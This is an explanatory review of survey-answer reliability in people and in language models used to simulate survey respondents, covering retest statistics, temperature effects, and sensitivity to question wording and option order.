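If answers correlate at 0.50 between the first and second interviews, 0.50 between the second and third, and 0.45 between the first and third, their reliability is 0.50 × 0.50 / 0.45, or 0.56. Stability, the correlation between the underlying opinions at the first and third interviews, is the observed correlation divided by the reliability, 0.45 / 0.56, or 0.81.

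The derivation assumes that the question is equally reliable in all three interviews, that the errors are unrelated to the true scores and to one another, and that a person's opinion in the first interview affects their opinion in the third only through the second. Wiley and Wiley proposed a variant in 1970 that assumes equal error variance instead of equal reliability. This allows reliability to rise as people's opinions spread out and fall as they come together.

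Valera gives an example in which the method works well. Seventy-four adults took a knowledge test before a three-day course on family planning, immediately after it, and six months later. Their scores before and after the course correlated at only 0.59, so anyone relying on a simple retest would have judged the test mediocre. Heise's formula gives a reliability of 0.98. The correlation was low because some people had learned more than others, which changed their ranking.

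In a second study, Valera gave 30 high school students attitude questions about the environment. For one set of questions, the estimated stability between the first two tests was above 1, which is impossible for a correlation. Small samples can easily produce such results because the formula divides by r13. In the worked example, the reliability would have been 0.63 if r13 had been 0.40 instead of 0.45, and 0.50 if r13 had been 0.50. *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* warns that the estimates can vary greatly between samples, especially when opinions are not very stable, and that small violations of the assumption about how opinions change can badly bias the estimates.

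That assumption is questionable for attitudes. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey examined 183 questions on attitudes and behaviour from the General Social Survey's panels of Americans, interviewed between 2006 and 2014. The pattern was complicated, but it was more consistent with people having settled dispositions than with people continually updating their views. If people temporarily move away from a settled position, the first interview helps to predict the third even when we know the second, and Heise's formula gives the wrong result.

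A simple case shows the size of the mistake. Suppose a question has a true reliability of 0.70, and real but temporary changes of mind reduce the correlation between true scores in any two interviews to 0.80. All three observed correlations are then 0.70 × 0.80, or 0.56. Heise's formula gives a reliability of 0.56 instead of 0.70, and a stability of 1, because it treats every temporary change as error.

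Interviewing people can also change them. Halpern-Manners, Warren and Torche (2017), in *Panel Conditioning in the General Social Survey*, found convincing evidence that taking part in one round of that survey affected later answers to at least some questions. Someone who has never thought about a subject may start to notice it in the news after an interviewer asks about it. Memory can distort Heise's estimate, just as it can distort a simple retest, because the formula counts a mistake that someone remembers and repeats as part of the true score.

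Heise's method also can't settle the argument between Converse and Achen, because it estimates how much error there is but not where it comes from. Converse's correlations were about the same over four years as over two. If all three correlations are 0.4, the formula gives a reliability of 0.4 and a stability of 1, meaning true scores never changed and 60% of the variance in the answers was error. Achen can attribute that error to vague questions, Converse to guessing, and Zaller and Feldman to the different ideas that come to mind on different days.

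### Facts and attitudes

People report facts more reliably than attitudes. According to *Estimating Reliability in Cross-National Longitudinal Survey Measures*, Duane Alwin found in 2007 that factual questions had an average reliability of 0.85, compared with 0.66 to 0.68 for non-factual ones. The paper attributes these figures to the General Social Survey, but a description of Alwin's research lists six panel surveys of Americans, three of them election studies, which together supplied estimates for more than 450 questions. Hout and Hastings also found attitude questions less reliable than factual ones in their 2016 study of the General Social Survey's own panels.

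Even for factual questions, 15% of the variance is error. People forget, round off, or count differently from one interview to the next. For example, a person may include overtime in their income one year and leave it out the next. The same review of earlier work mentions a correlation of 0.85 between people's reports of their own income at two different times. For a question on satisfaction with life, reliability ranged from 0.68 to 0.74 across four countries, close to Alwin's average for questions that aren't factual.

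These averages are much higher than Converse's correlations, but the two are not directly comparable. Converse measured how well a person's answer predicted their answer two years later, and both error and real changes of opinion lower that correlation. Three-wave estimates like those from Heise's formula are meant to remove the effect of real change. Converse's questions also concerned national policy, and some were remote from most people's lives. He and his colleagues expected more consistent answers when a question was concrete, close to everyday life, or about a group everyone could recognise, and when the respondent cared about the issue.

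The number of answer options also matters. Alwin and Krosnick, in *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement*, estimated the reliability of 96 attitude measures from five national surveys that interviewed people three times. Questions with more response options tended to be more reliable. A likely reason is that a longer scale lets people express differences that a yes or no would hide. But it also gives them more ways to differ from their previous answer, so a question can distinguish people better and still get fewer identical answers.

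### People against a 95% pass mark

A strict standard for consistency might require a respondent to give identical answers to 95% of repeated questions. All the broad measures of opinion above fall well short of that. Converse's respondents took the same side 65% of the time after two years. In interviews only a few months apart, typically only about half of the public gives the same answer to a political question both times. In Park and colleagues' two-week retest, 1,052 Americans gave the same answer 79.5% of the time. Converse's hypothetical members of Congress would also miss the standard, at 18 in 20, or 90%.

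Alwin's figures are reliabilities, so they need converting before we can compare them with the pass mark. For yes-or-no questions this is straightforward. If the same share of people says yes both times, the correlation between their answers is equal to kappa, and the formula for kappa can be turned round:

agreement = chance agreement + correlation × (1 − chance agreement)

When opinion is evenly split, chance agreement is 50%, and people need a correlation of 0.90 to reach 95%. When 90% of people say yes, chance agreement is 82%, and a correlation of 0.72 is enough. The table shows what various correlations would mean in practice:

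| | Correlation | Agreement, opinion split 50–50 | Agreement, opinion split 90–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average factual question | 0.85 | 92.5% | 97% |
| Average question that isn't factual | 0.67 | 83.5% | 94% |
| Power and housing, 1956 to 1958 | 0.24 | 62% | 86% |

The first two rows treat Alwin's averages as if they came from yes-or-no questions and nobody had really changed their mind. Real change would lower the agreement further. Even under these favourable assumptions, people would pass only on factual questions with a lopsided split. They would narrowly fail on evenly split factual questions. They would also fail on attitude questions, though only narrowly when nearly everyone holds the same view.

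Reaching 95% agreement is much harder on rating scales. Suppose 100 people rate a statement from 1 to 5, with 20 people at each point. When they rate it again, 60 give the same answer and 40 move by one point, with equal numbers moving up and down between each pair of neighbouring points. The correlation between the two sets of ratings is 0.90, higher than Alwin's average for facts, but exact agreement is only 60%. If all changes were still of one point, 95% agreement would require a correlation of almost 0.99. The same difficulty arises with moral statements rated on a six-point scale.

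People would therefore miss a 95% mark on most policy questions, on attitudes that divide the public, and on almost any rating scale where people often move by a point. Many would also miss it on facts they have to estimate, such as income. They would be most likely to reach it on simple facts that don't change, such as country of birth, and on questions that nearly everyone answers the same way. Reaching it on the second kind wouldn't mean much, because chance agreement is already so high.

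## How models score when the same question is repeated

A researcher can ask a model the same question twice by drawing a second answer from the same prompt, by entering the prompt again in a new session, or by coming back months later, when the provider may be running a different model under the same name.

A new session with a language model starts from only the text of the prompt, unless the product stores notes on earlier conversations or adds the date. A person who retakes a survey after two weeks has had two weeks of news, may be in a different mood, and half remembers the first survey. None of this applies to the model, so repeating the question measures only the chance variation in its answers, while a human retest also picks up these other influences.

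Repeating the question inside one conversation is a different test, because the first answer is part of the text the model continues and the model can copy it. The equivalent for a person would be retaking a survey with their first answers in front of them.

Agreement between runs also depends on the temperature setting. The software raises the probability of each answer to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. Take the model from earlier that puts 70% on "5" and 30% on "3":

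| Temperature | Probability of "5" | Probability of "3" | Two draws match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 57% | 43% | 51% |
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 16% | 74% |
| 0.15 | 99.6% | 0.4% | 99% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The model is the same in every row. At a temperature of 0 it always picks its most probable answer, so agreement is perfect apart from small technical differences between runs. Agreement would be just as high if the model had put only 51% on "5", so complete agreement at this setting is mostly a result of the temperature.

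Among these repeats, the model's true score can change only when a later version answers. If an update lowers the probability of "5" from 70% to 40%, the true score falls from 4.4 to 3.8. Two answers from the old version match 58% of the time and two from the new version 52%, but an answer from the old version matches one from the new version only 46% of the time (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6). Running each version several times would let the researcher separate the change from the noise, much as a third interview does with people.

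Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, found that an identical prompt to an early ChatGPT model gave significantly different results over three months. Park and colleagues warn that the model behind their simulated people may also change between versions. They first built the simulations with OpenAI's GPT-4o, then rebuilt them with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. When the models were given only a person's demographic details, GPT-4o's answers varied nearly as much as those of real people, while Opus's had only 70% of the human spread. Park and colleagues changed models deliberately, but if a provider made a similar change halfway through a study, the researcher could mistake the effect for a change in public opinion.

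### Simulations of 1,052 Americans

Park and colleagues made the most direct comparison, because they repeated questions to both people and simulations of those people. They recruited American adults from an online panel, with quotas for age, gender, race, region, education and party. An automated voice interviewer spent about two hours asking each participant about their life and opinions. The participants then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey and a 44-statement personality questionnaire, played five economic games for real money, and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. By the recruitment firm's count, 1,458 people finished the first round, and 1,052 of them finished the second.

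The human retest rate of about 80% on the survey questions varies by subject. People repeated 85% of their answers about facts and behaviour, 79% on social and moral issues, 78% on politics, and 76% when describing themselves, for example their health or happiness. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.63 for both the facts and the self-descriptions. Exact agreement was higher for the facts only because people were more likely to match on them by chance.

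These figures probably make people look somewhat more consistent than they are. Park and colleagues compared the two-week retest correlations for 131 of their questions with the reliabilities that Hout and Hastings had estimated from the General Social Survey's own panels. The retest correlations averaged 0.81 and the reliabilities 0.73. The retest correlation was higher for 108 of the questions, even though real changes of mind should make it lower than the reliability. Park and colleagues suggest that few people changed their minds in two weeks and some remembered their first answers, or that the online form made answers more consistent.

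To retest the simulations, they chose 200 of the participants and ran Claude Opus 5.5 twice with identical settings. In one set of simulations, the prompt contained the transcript of the person's interview, and in the other it also contained their answers to other survey questions.

| | Simulation from interview | Simulation from interview and survey | The same 200 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey questions, same answer | 96% | 95% | 80% |
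| Survey questions with a number as the answer, correlation across people | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| Personality statements, same answer | 92% | 91% | 58% |
| Personality traits, correlation across people | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Economic games, same choice | 89% | 87% | 53% |
| Economic games, correlation across people | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.44 |

The simulations were more consistent than the people on every measure for which Park and colleagues give a human figure. On the survey questions, people changed about 20 answers in 100, while their simulations changed four or five. The paper gives no human figure for the experiments, where the simulations were least consistent, changing 22 or 23 answers in 100.

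One reason for the difference is that the simulation had exactly the same material both times. A participant who lost their job between the two rounds might have answered differently in the second, but the prompt still contained the transcript of the earlier interview. The model could also find some answers in the transcript, and these should be the same both times. Park and colleagues estimated that a transcript included the answer to about one survey question in ten and enough information to infer it for roughly another four in ten.

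The prompt also matters because its instruction was to "predict how this person answered" each question, and a good prediction varies less than the behaviour it predicts. If a participant would answer "5" on 70% of occasions and "3" on the others, a simulation that always answers "5" will match the recorded answer 70% of the time, while one that gives each answer at the same rates as the person will match only 58% of the time. Park and colleagues judge their survey simulations mainly by how many recorded answers they match, so the second simulation would score lower even though it imitates the person more faithfully.

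For a simulated panel that is meant to vary its answers as people do, a score of 96% is worse than 80%. The higher score also isn't evidence that Claude has firm views of its own, because Claude was making predictions about somebody else.

### Several retest figures for one personality test

The personality results show how much depends on the choice of statistic. Park and colleagues give at least four figures for how consistently the same kind of people answered the same questionnaire:

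| What they compared | Human retest |
|---|---|
| Answers to the 44 statements, exact agreement | 58% |
| Answers to the 44 statements, correlation within each person | 0.71 |
| Scores on the five traits, correlation across people | 0.88 |
| Scores on the five traits, correlation within each person | 0.95 |

The first three figures come from the 200 people whose simulations Park and colleagues ran twice, and the last comes from the full sample. The correlation across people was 0.86 in the full sample, so the choice of people makes little difference. The rise from 0.71 to 0.95 comes largely from averaging about nine statements into each trait score, and partly from the similar shape of most people's profiles.

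The simulations scored 91% or 92% on exact answers to the statements, while people scored 58%. The gap was much smaller on the within-person trait measure, where both simulations scored above 0.99 and people scored 0.95. Simulations and people would look about equally steady on that measure alone. The correlation across people is the best measure of the reliability of trait scores, because it shows whether those who scored high the first time scored high again.

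The gap is even wider for the games, in which participants decided, for example, how much of $5 to share with a stranger and how much of $4 to put into a common fund. Park and colleagues' main measure, the correlation between each person's five choices and their five choices two weeks later, averaged 0.90. But most people give large amounts in the same games and small amounts in the others, so the choices of two strangers would also correlate. Within a single game, the correlation across people averaged 0.44, ranging from 0.31 for the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose whether to cooperate, to 0.50 for the amount sent to a partner in a trust game. A simulated player could therefore score high on the main measure without showing which people are generous.

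That measure also leaves out anyone whose five choices all have the same value, because there is no variation to correlate, even if they repeat those choices exactly. The human figure of 0.90 therefore covers 1,007 of the 1,052 participants.

### The spread between simulated people

When researchers rerun a group of simulated people, they can also compute the intraclass correlation, or ICC, which like any reliability figure depends on how much the respondents differ. Take a questionnaire scored from 1 to 5, and suppose that a simulated person's score has a variance of 0.04 from run to run, or a standard deviation of 0.2. If the simulated people differ from one another with a variance of 0.36, the ICC is

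0.36 / (0.36 + 0.04) = 0.90

If they differ with a variance of only 0.04, it is

0.04 / (0.04 + 0.04) = 0.50

The first result is excellent and the second is poor by the usual rules of thumb, although the simulated people are equally consistent in both groups.

Researchers have a good deal of control over how much simulated people differ. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė had 37 models answer as Lithuanian employees, each described on a profile card, and varied how much the card disclosed. When they changed only a person's role between manager and non-manager, the answers moved by about 0.49 of a human standard deviation. Changing only the gender moved them by 0.06. Suppose one group of simulated employees is identical except that half are managers, and a second group is identical except that half are women. If every score moves by those average amounts, the variance between people is 0.06 in the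 first group and 0.0009 in the second. If the same model answers for both groups, with a run-to-run variance of 0.04 on the same scale, the ICC would be 0.60 for the first and 0.02 for the second.

Stereotyping can raise the ICC too. Bang and colleagues found that when they gave models only a basic profile, the gap between simulated Democrats and Republicans was 1.4 to 2.2 times the real one. If people differ only by party and the two parties are the same size, doubling the gap between the parties quadruples the variance between people, which would raise an ICC of 0.50 to 0.80.

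This is a reason for caution when a researcher reports that a model's ICC has reached a published human value. The model may have reached it by repeating itself or by exaggerating the differences between people. The human value also normally comes from other respondents, and if it is a retest figure, it includes the effects of any changes in their lives between the two surveys, which are absent from reruns of a model.

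Human reference data from the right country and questionnaire may still reflect unusual circumstances. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė surveyed 263 employees in March and April 2020, during Lithuania's first COVID-19 lockdown. Cronbach's alpha for the employees' attitudes to change at work was at the high end of published values, and the researchers think the lockdown may have made those attitudes unusually prominent and coherent. Because the employees answered only once, the survey provides no retest correlation and cannot show how often they would have changed their answers.

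Alpha has a worse problem when simulated people hardly differ. If they all give the same answers, all the variances are zero and alpha is undefined. If nearly all of them do, alpha depends on a few stray answers. Suppose 100 simulated people answer four items, and 396 of the 400 answers are "4" while the other four are "5". If one person gives all four of the "5" answers, the items vary together perfectly and alpha is 1. If four people give one each, all on different items, alpha is about −0.04.

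When Park and colleagues gave Opus only demographic details, all 1,052 simulated people gave the same answer to each of the questions about happiness, income and spending on roads. As a result, no correlation could be computed for 210 of the 2,556 pairs of questions. In Bang and colleagues' study, every simulated person that Google's Gemma model produced under one set of instructions gave the same answer on whether an atheist should be allowed to teach. A retest on such a question would show 100% exact agreement, even though the simulation had lost every difference between people. A researcher who reports alpha or an ICC for a simulated sample should therefore also report the spread of its answers alongside the spread of human answers.

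Another mistake is to compare a correlation for people with a variance for a model. Suppose people have a retest correlation of 0.80 on a five-point question, and a model's answers have a variance of 0.05 over repeated runs. The variance depends on the units. If the researcher rescaled the answers to run from 0 to 1, the variance would fall to about 0.003, but the correlation would stay the same.

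A fair comparison requires the variance of the human answers, because it determines whether people or the model are more consistent. With a correlation of 0.80, a fifth of that variance is inconsistency. If the variance is 1.25, the inconsistent part is 0.25, five times the model's 0.05. If most people agree on the question and the variance is only 0.20, the inconsistent part is 0.04, slightly less than the model's.

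### Too random or too certain

Park and colleagues found simulations that were much more consistent than people, while Bang and colleagues found some that were much less consistent. The second study helps explain this difference.

Their main human benchmark came from 622 people whom earlier researchers had recruited online. These people rated 14 statements on climate, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes on seven-point scales, and most rated them again ten days later. The retest correlation was between 0.65 and 0.75, depending on how strongly people identified with a party. (Strong partisans were slightly less consistent than independents, which isn't what Converse's account would lead one to expect if partisanship indicates political interest.)

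Bang and colleagues told two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-26B, to answer as people with the same age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. They then tried several popular ways of making simulated people more varied. The table gives the reliability of each kind of simulation as a share of the human retest correlation, so 1 means equal to people:

| Description of the simulated person | Qwen | Gemma |
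|---|---|---|
| Basic profile | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Basic profile, higher temperature | 0.34 | 0.90 |
| Profile with an instruction to allow for mixed views | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Profile rewritten as a first-person backstory | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| Profile with a life story written by the model | 0.43 | 0.98 |
| Independent life story matched to the profile | 0.59 | 0.61 |

Bang and colleagues report that Qwen had 33% to 59% of human reliability with these remedies. It had only 52% with the basic profile, so added randomness did not cause the whole shortfall. Higher temperature and most of the other remedies made an existing problem worse. Not all models have this problem. Gemma's probabilities were already more concentrated on particular answers, so a higher temperature had little effect.

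When real people answered the same question twice, ten days apart, their answers moved from one side of the scale's midpoint to the other in 8.1% of cases. For people simulated with Qwen, this happened in 14.9% to 18.1% of cases, depending on the kind of simulated person. A researcher who interviewed these simulated people before and after a news event would find that many of them had switched sides even if the event had no effect.

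A simulation can match the overall distribution of opinion perfectly and still give inconsistent answers when a question is repeated. For comparison, Bang and colleagues built a sampler that used no language model and drew each answer at random from the real distribution for the person's party. It had the right percentages for Democrats, independents and Republicans, but its reliability was only 0.13 of the human level. Party was the only thing that distinguished one respondent from another, and everything else about an answer changed with each draw.

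Bang and colleagues also tried lowering the temperature, which makes any of these simulated people more consistent. At a temperature of 0.05, Qwen's basic profiles reached 0.94 of human reliability. But the lower temperature only made the answers less random. It added no information about how members of one party differ, so the model gave nearly every Democrat the typical Democratic answers. The gap between the correlations among simulated answers and those among real answers rose from 1.65 to 2.54, while two samples of real people differed by 1.10.

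In some cases no temperature, however low, produced human-level reliability, because the researchers later adjusted the simulated answers to match the percentages in a real survey. Suppose the model gives every simulated Democrat a 100% chance of answering "6", but half of real Democrats answer "6" and half "7". The adjustment cannot identify which simulated Democrats should change their answer, so it gives each of them a 50% chance of either. The percentages then match the survey, but each simulated Democrat chooses between "6" and "7" at random in every interview, so reliability among them falls to zero.

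Bang and colleagues' own method first adds the missing differences between simulated people. It gives each person a level of interest in politics, a set of values, and some issues on which they are more liberal or more conservative than others with the same politics. People with less interest in politics get more of these exceptions. The software draws the exceptions at random once and keeps them in the person's description, so they are the same in every interview. The researchers then make the model's answers less random by lowering its temperature to 0.15.

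With Qwen, combining the low temperature with the exceptions produced 0.95 of human reliability and a correlation error of 1.68. The simulated people switched sides in 7.4% of cases, close to the 8.1% for real people. Reliability was 0.54 without the low temperature, and the correlation error rose to 1.85 without the exceptions.

The same settings made Gemma's simulated people too consistent. Their reliability was 1.24 times the human level, and they switched sides in only 0.4% of cases, a twentieth of the human rate. Their correlations were still at least as realistic as those of the other Gemma simulations, so a researcher who checked only the correlations would have missed how rarely they switched sides. The temperature that suited Qwen was too low for Gemma, and anyone using the method to study opinion change would have to set the temperature separately for each model.

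The ratio of a model's reliability to people's also depends on how long researchers waited before asking people again. Bang and colleagues took their human figure for the General Social Survey from a panel interviewed two years apart, and their figure for the 14 political statements from a ten-day retest. A simulation with a reliability of 0.60 matches people if their retest correlation is 0.60, but reaches only 80% of human reliability if their correlation is 0.75. Park and colleagues found that their two-week correlations were higher than the two-year ones for 118 of 131 questions. Using a two-week retest instead of the two-year panel may therefore make a simulation that matched people look unreliable, or one that seemed too consistent look about right.

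Bang and colleagues also tested GPT-6.1-Sol, an OpenAI model. They couldn't see its probabilities, so they called it twice for each simulated person. With every kind of description, it was at least as reliable as people. With the basic profile, its reliability was 1.38 times the human level, which is close to perfect repetition when people correlate at about 0.7. However, GPT-6.1-Sol answered all 14 questions together, so it could make each answer fit the ones before it, whereas the open models answered each question separately.

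This agrees with Park and colleagues' result for Opus and suggests that the main risk with the newest commercial models is too little variation between interviews. A small open model like Qwen may vary too much. But the studies differ in more than the model. Qwen answered without reasoning first and knew six facts about each person, while Opus could reason before answering and had a transcript with thousands of the person's own words. Park and colleagues reran only the simulations that included an interview, so they didn't test whether Opus would also repeat 96% of its answers when it had only a short demographic profile, which is what many simulated surveys use.

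## Which changes of wording and format move people and models

A retest leaves the question alone. Survey researchers have also changed questions on purpose to see whether people's answers move, and one of the best-known results dates from 1940. An American polling firm asked one sample of the public whether the United States should "allow" public speeches against democracy, and asked a second, matching sample whether it should "forbid" them. Donald Rugg published the results in 1941:

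| Wording | Against the speeches | Willing to permit them | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should the United States allow them? | 62% | 21% | 17% |
| Should the United States forbid them? | 46% | 39% | 15% |

Forbidding something means not allowing it, but among people who gave an opinion, 75% would "not allow" the speeches and only 54% would "forbid" them. This is perhaps because "forbid" sounds harsher.

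Rugg's experiment was an early split-ballot experiment, in which random halves of a sample get different versions of a question. A response effect is a shift in answers that comes from a question's wording, order or format rather than its subject. The sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser ran many split-ballot experiments in American surveys in the 1970s and collected them in a 1981 book. When they repeated Rugg's experiment, Americans had become much more tolerant of the speeches, but the gap between "forbid" and "not allow" remained.

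Their test of acquiescence used two opposite statements about crime. About 60% of one group agreed that individuals are more to blame for it than social conditions, and about 57% of another group agreed with the reverse. These figures add up to 117%, so if the groups were alike, at least 17% of people would have agreed with both statements.

The order of the options had less regular effects. On some questions, an option gained around ten percentage points when interviewers read it out last, but on many others the order made no clear difference. When a middle option was added, such as leaving a law as it is, 10 to 20% of respondents typically chose it. Offering "don't know" as an option, or first asking people whether they had an opinion, raised the share who reported no opinion by about 20 points on average.

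Some of these effects are better evidence of inconsistency than others. Someone who agrees with two opposite statements has contradicted themselves, but someone who says "don't know" only when the question offers that option has not, because the other version gave them no easy way to say it.

### Shifted totals and changed answers

A split-ballot experiment measures how far a group's totals move, whereas many tests of models count how many individual answers change. Comparing the two directly can be badly misleading.

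Suppose 100 people answer two versions of a yes-or-no question, and 60 say yes each time:

| | Yes to version B | No to version B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes to version A | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| No to version A | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Of the 100 people, 20 switched from yes to no and 20 from no to yes, so 40% changed their answer. Kappa is only 0.17, which means that answers to one version are a poor predictor of answers to the other. But in a split-ballot experiment each person sees only one version, so the researcher would find 60% saying yes in both groups and report no effect. If a model then changed 40% of its answers between the same two versions, it would look far less consistent than people, even though people had changed their answers at the same rate.

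The totals do limit how many people could have changed sides. If a share p of people take one side in the first version and a share q take the same side in the second, the share who change is at least the difference between p and q, and at most the smaller of p + q and 2 − p − q. Among the people with an opinion in Rugg's experiment, between 21% and 71% would have changed sides. If a question splits 60/40 in both versions, the range is 0 to 80%.

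Researchers have to give both versions to the same people to find out how many answers a rewording changes, and even then some answers change for other reasons. In Park and colleagues' retest, people changed about a fifth of their survey answers after two weeks, although the questions were identical. If 30% of answers change after a rewording and 20% would have changed anyway, the wording accounts for about ten points. Measuring the effect of wording therefore requires the same people to answer the original version twice and the reworded version once.

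With a model, the totals are more informative, because the two distributions determine how often two independent answers match. The model from earlier that puts 70% on "5" and 30% on "3" will give the same answer twice only 58% of the time, even if a new wording has no effect. A group's totals don't determine how often its members repeat their answers, because each person has their own tendencies.

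### Human response effects in models

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, made one of the first systematic comparisons. They took questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans and changed them in five ways that earlier experiments had found to affect people:

| Change | Expected effect on people |
|---|---|
| Turn a neutral question into "Wouldn't you agree ...?" | More agreement |
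| Swap "allow" for "forbid" | Fewer people willing to forbid than to not allow |
| Reverse the order of the options | More choices of whichever option is at the top |
| Add "don't know" to a scale with a middle option | Fewer choices of the middle |
| Remove the middle option | More choices of the mild options on either side |

They also made three control changes that should not affect people. One introduced occasional wrong letters, another swapped two letters inside longer words, and the last scrambled the letters between the first and last of a word, as in "Do you thnik that pvarite citziens". Altogether they had 2,578 pairs of original and changed questions.

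They tested nine models, seven from the Llama 2 family and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. For each question they drew 50 answers at a temperature of 1, as if 50 people had responded, and measured how the number of answers choosing the relevant option differed after the change. They averaged this shift over the questions of each type and tested whether the average differed from zero. A model that resembled people would shift in the expected direction on the five response effects and show no shift on the controls.

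None of the nine models moved in the human direction on all five response effects, and all of them shifted significantly after some of the control changes. The largest Llama 2 model came closest to the human pattern, but the control changes still significantly affected its answers to the questions for three of the five effects.

Further training made the mismatch worse. Developers turn a basic language model into a chat model partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers guide the training. The chat versions of Llama 2 were generally less affected than the basic versions by changes that move people, and more affected by control changes, which shouldn't move people. In 29 cases a control change significantly affected both versions of a model. The chat version shifted more in 23 of them, and its shifts were on average 81% larger.

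Earlier experiments had found that people who are confident of their opinions are less easily moved by wording. Tjuatja and colleagues found no such pattern in language models. Models that were more uncertain, with original answers more spread out over the options, were not more likely to shift.

This is good evidence that these models did not respond to wording as people do, but weaker evidence of how consistent they were. The measure is an average shift in one direction, so if a change adds 20 yes answers on half of the questions and removes 20 on the other half, the average is zero, however unstable the model. The comparison with people is also indirect, because nobody gave people the altered Pew questions. Tjuatja and colleagues assumed that effects from older experiments would carry over to them. Some of the pairs also differ in more than the intended wording. In their printed example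 for "allow" and "forbid", one version asks whether voting is a privilege that can be limited, and the other asks whether it is a fundamental right that should not be forbidden in any way. A person could say yes to one and no to the other for reasons unrelated to the word "forbidden".

Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, extended this work to newer models and a survey from outside the United States. They chose 62 questions from the World Values Survey, which covers many countries, and changed each in ten ways. Four changes affected the answer options: reversing their order, removing "don't know", adding or removing a middle option, and adding a plea that ended "You better do not refuse the answer." Five affected the question: three introduced different types of typing error, one substituted synonyms,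 and one paraphrased the whole question. The tenth combined a paraphrase with reversed options. They put each version to nine models 25 times, producing 167,400 simulated interviews in total.

All nine models favoured the last option. Rupprecht and colleagues reversed the order of the options and measured how much more often each model chose the original first option once it came last. The increase ranged from 5% to about 2,000%. The largest figure must partly reflect a low starting point, because even a small rise is a large percentage increase when a model almost never chose the option before.

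Whether this bias is human-like depends on how the person takes the survey. People tend to favour early options when they read a questionnaire and late ones when they hear it (Rupprecht and colleagues). The models received text but favoured late options, the opposite of what we would expect from human readers. Order effects this strong also make it unclear how much of the models' preferences would remain without them. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites earlier work in which adjusting for order and labelling moved models' answers towards an even spread over the options.

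To measure sensitivity to the changes, Rupprecht and colleagues counted the questions on which the 25 answers to the changed version had exactly the same distribution as the 25 original ones. The table gives their results for five of the models:

| | Options reversed | "Don't know" removed | Middle option changed | Plea added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 69% | 76% | 55% | 74% |
| Mistral-7B | 68% | 81% | 53% | 74% |
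| Llama-3.3-70B | 50% | 73% | 60% | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 39% | 27% | 35% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0% | 11% | 3% | 11% |

They conclude that larger models are more robust. That holds clearly within the Llama family, but Mistral-7B, which is smaller than Llama-3.1-8B, did about as well as Gemini-1.5-Pro, so size can't be the whole explanation.

An exact match is also a demanding test for any model that varies its answers. If a model answers "5" with 70% probability and "3" with 30%, two sets of 25 answers to the same prompt will have identical distributions only about 12% of the time. Rupprecht and colleagues found that smaller models gave more varied answers when asked the same question repeatedly. Some of the low scores in the table therefore probably come from randomness, and a second set of 25 answers to the unchanged question would show how large this effect is.

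### Reworded scales and paraphrased questions

In *Do LLMs Give Consistent Opinions?*, Kandlinger, Ma and colleagues (2026) kept the questions the same and changed the answer scales, for example by rewording the options, changing their number or reversing the scale. They gave each of 1,235 opinion questions five reworded scales and six orders of options, and also varied the labels in front of the options. They tested eight open models, each in a base version and an instruction-tuned version, which was trained further on examples of instructions and good responses.

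The base models did very badly. They favoured the first options, their answers depended on the labels, and they sometimes completely reversed their opinion when the scale changed. Instruction tuning roughly halved the variance of the answers, and the tuned models mostly treated equivalent scales as equivalent. When the options were in random order, removing labels such as letters made the tuned models more consistent. Kandlinger and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between the label and the option it stands for.

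The Llama 2 chat models, by contrast, were more sensitive to control changes than the base models. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because those control changes were mainly typing errors in the question, while the changes here were to the scale, and the models differ too. Neither set of results supports a claim as broad as "training makes models more consistent". The direction of the order bias also varies, since the base models here preferred early options and the models in the World Values Survey test preferred late ones.

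*Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt* (Alhetelah and Ahmad, 2026) reports milder effects from paraphrasing the question itself. The researchers had a model write 200 opinion questions on technology, public policy, work and education, and five paraphrases of each. They then told five models to answer only "Yes", "No" or "Neither", at a temperature of 0. For each question, they calculated the share of answers that matched the most common one. That share averaged about 90% or 91% for DeepSeek Reasoner, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and was somewhat lower for GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA 3 70B.

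That score is more lenient than exact agreement. If four of five paraphrases get the same answer, the score is 80%, but only six of the ten possible pairs of answers match. It can't fall below 40%, because with five answers and three options, at least two answers must match. A score of 91% therefore can't be compared directly with Park and colleagues' retest, in which people repeated 80% of their answers.

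The models differ much more in kappa than in raw agreement. Kappa between answers to the original questions and to the paraphrases was 0.67 for Claude, 0.64 for Gemini and DeepSeek, and only 0.31 for LLaMA and GPT-3.5. When raw agreement is high but kappa is low, one answer usually dominates. That would also explain why LLaMA and GPT-3.5 gave the same answer to 92.9% of the prompts.

No people answered these questions. A human comparison would have been useful because some paraphrases differ in meaning from the originals. One original question is "Do you believe higher education should be provided at no cost to students?" and a paraphrase of it is "Would it be fair to make university education accessible without financial burden?" Someone who favours low fees with generous grants could reasonably answer no to the first and yes to the second. One of the researchers checked all the paraphrases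 and corrected about 7% of them, but nobody measured whether a second person would have accepted the rest.

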